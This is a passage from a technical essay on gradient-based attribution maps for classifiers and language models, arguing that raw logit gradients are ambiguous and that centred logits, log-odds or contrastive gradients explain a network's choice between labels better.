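| Positive for the top species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Negative for the top species | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for the second species | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for the second species | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The weighted contrast did better in every row. In the last row, keeping only the regions that the logit map marked as evidence against the second species made that species more probable relative to the first. Blurring may explain part of this increase, since it can make any two species harder to tell apart. The test also favours the weighted contrast because it scores the maps by the same kind of quantity that the weighted contrast differentiates, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain the choice between labels.

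A second experiment also tested the centred logit. Wang and Wang's "mean contrast" subtracts the average gradient of the other classes from the gradient of the chosen one. With C classes, this is the centred logit gradient multiplied by C/(C − 1), so the two maps look identical. In tests on nine pretrained networks, Eriksson and colleagues changed ImageNet photographs in small steps along each type of gradient, by at most 0.003 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. Steps along the weighted contrast or the difference from the strongest competitor raised accuracy and the probability of the target class. Steps along the raw logit gradient or the mean contrast raised the logit instead. Centring removes the ambiguity of the raw logit, but with 1000 classes it mostly compares the chosen class with unlikely labels.

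Eriksson and colleagues also found that the Grad-CAM maps for the raw logit and the mean contrast looked extremely similar on the bird photographs. They attributed this to the small factor by which the mean contrast multiplies each of the other classes, but there are 199 of those classes, so their average would still be large if their maps agreed. The maps must largely cancel, so the mean logit contributed little to the mean-contrast maps. This is expected after training by gradient descent with momentum, as here, because the sum of the class weights stays constant or shrinks. If the 200 class vectors started as independent random vectors, their average was only about 7% as long as a typical one. The comparison was by eye and used a late layer instead of pixels, but it is some evidence that a raw logit map of an ordinary classifier can be close to a map of its posterior.

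The raw logit maps for the two most probable species also resembled each other. Centring would have removed a shared shift, so the similarity must come from something that the two species have in common and the other species lack, such as the general shape of a seabird. Only a comparison between the two species removes this common feature.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives an example in which the image contains a boxer dog as well as an object of the class being explained. Grad-CAM applied to the softmax probability does not highlight the boxer. A logit map may highlight regions that belong to another class, but the probability map removes them by subtracting that class's map.

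How the map is displayed also matters. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numerical results closely, but their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, probably because the maps were drawn differently in some undocumented way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* that contrastive maps increased users' confidence compared with standard ones, but this does not show that the users understood the network better.

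### Avoiding logit gradients or centring them

Srinivas and Fleuret advised practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients or, if they cannot, to use them only for networks trained with score matching or a gradient-norm penalty. They also recommended scoring pixel-deletion tests by the change in probability or accuracy, because a change in the logit measures a ratio of implicit densities.

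Restricting the method to regularised networks is little help to someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use. They could train a regularised copy, but it would have its own posterior, so a map of the copy would not explain the original's decisions. The regularised networks in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments were also less accurate.

One can subtract the mean logit just before differentiating, without retraining and with no noticeable extra computation. If the last layer is linear, one can instead subtract the average class weight vector from each class's weight vector and the average bias from each class's bias. The predictions stay the same, and any tool that explains logits will then explain centred logits. Centring would also undo Lerma and Lucas's alteration to VGG19, provided that one subtracts the mean from the final logits.

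Centring also makes the gradient satisfy implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. The technical review by Wang and colleagues lists this among the widely accepted axioms for attribution methods. If "the same function" means the same probabilities, the raw logit gradient violates the axiom and the gradients of the other three outputs in the comparison satisfy it. Centring does discard information about typical images, which a supporter of the density view might object to, but that information has no effect on the network's choice of label.

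The advice on deletion tests is sound, although both recommended measures have drawbacks. Accuracy changes only when a predicted label flips, and a probability hardly changes while the network is confident. For example, if deleting some pixels lowers the probability from 0.9999 to 0.99, it falls by less than 0.01, but the log-odds halve, from 9.2 to 4.6. Scoring the test by the log-odds of the class against all the others would register such changes and still be unaffected by shifts shared by all the logits.

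A third option is to retrain only the last layer. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the features of frozen networks. To show the effect of a shared shift, they constructed two linear probes with the same predictions and the same cross-entropy loss, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation to both. They used a grid of photographs from different classes as the test image and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. This share was 65.7% for one probe and 11.9% for the other.

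Their remedy was binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and converts each logit into a probability on its own. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this loss, so training determines the shift. Probes trained this way gave better localised and more compact maps than probes trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The improvement held for many attribution methods and several types of pretraining, including the self-supervised method DINO and the image-text model CLIP.

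At the optimum, a logit trained with binary cross-entropy equals log( p(i | x) / (1 − p(i | x)) ), the log-odds of its class against all the others. Its gradient therefore equals the weighted contrast, and the raw logit describes the posterior without centring.

It is less certain that the shared shift caused the ordinary probes' poor maps. Gairola and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and their 11.9% came from a probe they constructed rather than trained. Plain gradient descent on cross-entropy cannot change the sum of the class weights, so a large shared shift would have to come from the initial weights or from an optimiser such as Adam. The improvement might instead come from comparing each class with its likely competitors, whereas an ordinary logit is closer to a comparison with the average class. Centring the ordinary probes and recomputing their maps would separate these explanations,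 because maps that stayed diffuse would rule out the shared shift as the cause.

### Raw logits in recent work

Evaluations of attribution methods still rely on single logits. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether an attribution method gives similar maps for inputs that the network treats as similar. Two images count as similar if their pixel values are close and the raw logit of the predicted class differs by at most a set amount δ.

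With two classes, logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.881, while logits of 3 and 2.9 give it only 0.525. The definition would count two images with these logits as equally treated because the first logit is the same. It would count an image with logits of 3 and 1 and another with logits of 103 and 101 as treated very differently, although their probabilities are the same. Kiourti and colleagues also required the predicted label to stay the same, and they chose a large δ, so the logit condition may have had little effect on their results. Using the log-odds would avoid the problem.

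The same issue arises in language models, where every possible next token is a class. The logit of a token is the dot product of the model's final hidden state with that token's unembedding vector. Adding one fixed vector to all the unembedding vectors changes every logit by the same amount and leaves the predictions unchanged.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for attention heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the answer does not repeat the text's wording. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. They scored each head by the dot product of its output with the unembedding vector of the correct answer token. They subtracted from this score the average contribution the head drew from the rest of the text, so the contrast is between positions, not tokens.

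Suppose that every token's unembedding vector has 4 as its first entry, that the second entries average zero over the vocabulary, and that the correct token's vector is (4, 1). A head that writes (1, 0) adds 4 to every logit, so it changes no probability. A head that writes (0, 2) adds 2 to the correct token's logit and leaves the average logit unchanged. The raw score still ranks the useless head first, because that head adds more to the correct token's logit. Contrasting positions does not correct the ranking if the useless head writes its output only when it reads the relevant sentence. Subtracting the average unembedding vector from the correct token's vector does correct it, giving the useless head a score of 0 and the other head a score of 2.

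This could matter in practice, because the average vector was nearly as long as a typical token's vector in the language models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with standard Adam. But Gema and colleagues ran a check that does not depend on logits. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to zero, compared with 0.292 when they disabled the heads chosen by the best earlier method. Generated text depends only on the probabilities, so the shared component can't have dominated the ranking in that model, though it may have caused individual heads to be ranked wrongly.

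Circuit tracing follows a language model's output back through its internal components. *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then draws the result as an attribution graph. *ADAG* (2026), which describes groups of components automatically, selects neurons by backpropagating from the sum of the k largest output logits. Adding a function g to every logit adds kg to this sum, so a neuron that raises all logits equally can enter the graph without affecting any prediction. Centring the logits, by subtracting their mean from each one, removes this effect. Users of an attribution graph should check in the code whether the trace starts from raw or centred logits.

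### What an object-shaped map can establish

Suppose a gradient map for "dog" clearly shows a dog. If the map comes from the log-probability or the log-odds, it shows that small changes to the dog's pixels would affect the network's preference for "dog" more than equally small changes elsewhere. If it comes from a raw logit, this conclusion holds only if the mean logit has a small gradient. Neither map shows what would happen if the dog were removed, because that is a large change.

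A clear map is weak evidence that the network relied on the right features. Networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty or against adversarial changes have clearer maps than ordinary networks, so the clarity may come from a smoother network. Lerma and Lucas also note that methods like Grad-CAM locate the predicted class's object well, but that the object's location does not necessarily explain the output. The maps for "zebra" and "elephant" located both animals but did not explain either label.

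Wang and Wang warn against our tendency to trust a map that matches what we see in the image, because a network may base its prediction on something unexpected, such as a person in the corner of a bird photograph. A map that misses the object can therefore be more accurate than one that highlights it. Lerma and Lucas mention a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark on the photographs, where a good attribution method should highlight the watermark.

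Two simple checks can reveal more than the map's appearance. One is to compute the same map for the second most probable label. If the two maps look alike, the original shows where the object is but not what decided between the labels. The other is to blur the highlighted region and compare the change in the log-odds with the change from blurring other regions of equal size. The blurred image may be unlike anything in the training data, so it is better to try several ways of replacing the region's pixels.

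### Explaining a network or learning about its data

A hospital that wants to know why its classifier misread a particular X-ray needs an explanation of that network, including its peculiarities, so it should not average gradient maps over several networks or switch to a robust one. The natural choice is the gradient of the difference between the logits of the wrong and the correct diagnosis, or of the log-odds if no single alternative stands out.

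A researcher who wants to learn which features of a tissue sample indicate a disease has the opposite need, and can benefit from averaging gradients over independently trained networks or from using robust networks. Srinivas and Fleuret's recommendation of regularised networks suits this researcher better than the hospital. They wrote that the gradients of these networks estimate the gradient of the data distribution more reliably, and may be useful even though they are not directly related to the network's decisions.

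Even then, a researcher mainly learns from a classifier how the classes differ. The map may omit a feature that is equally typical of diseased and healthy tissue, and it may include a feature with no association with the disease because that feature helps the classifier cancel noise, as the second feature does in the first Gaussian example. To learn what diseased tissue typically looks like, a researcher should train a generative model on it, such as a class-conditional diffusion model, which directly estimates the class-conditional score of noisy images.
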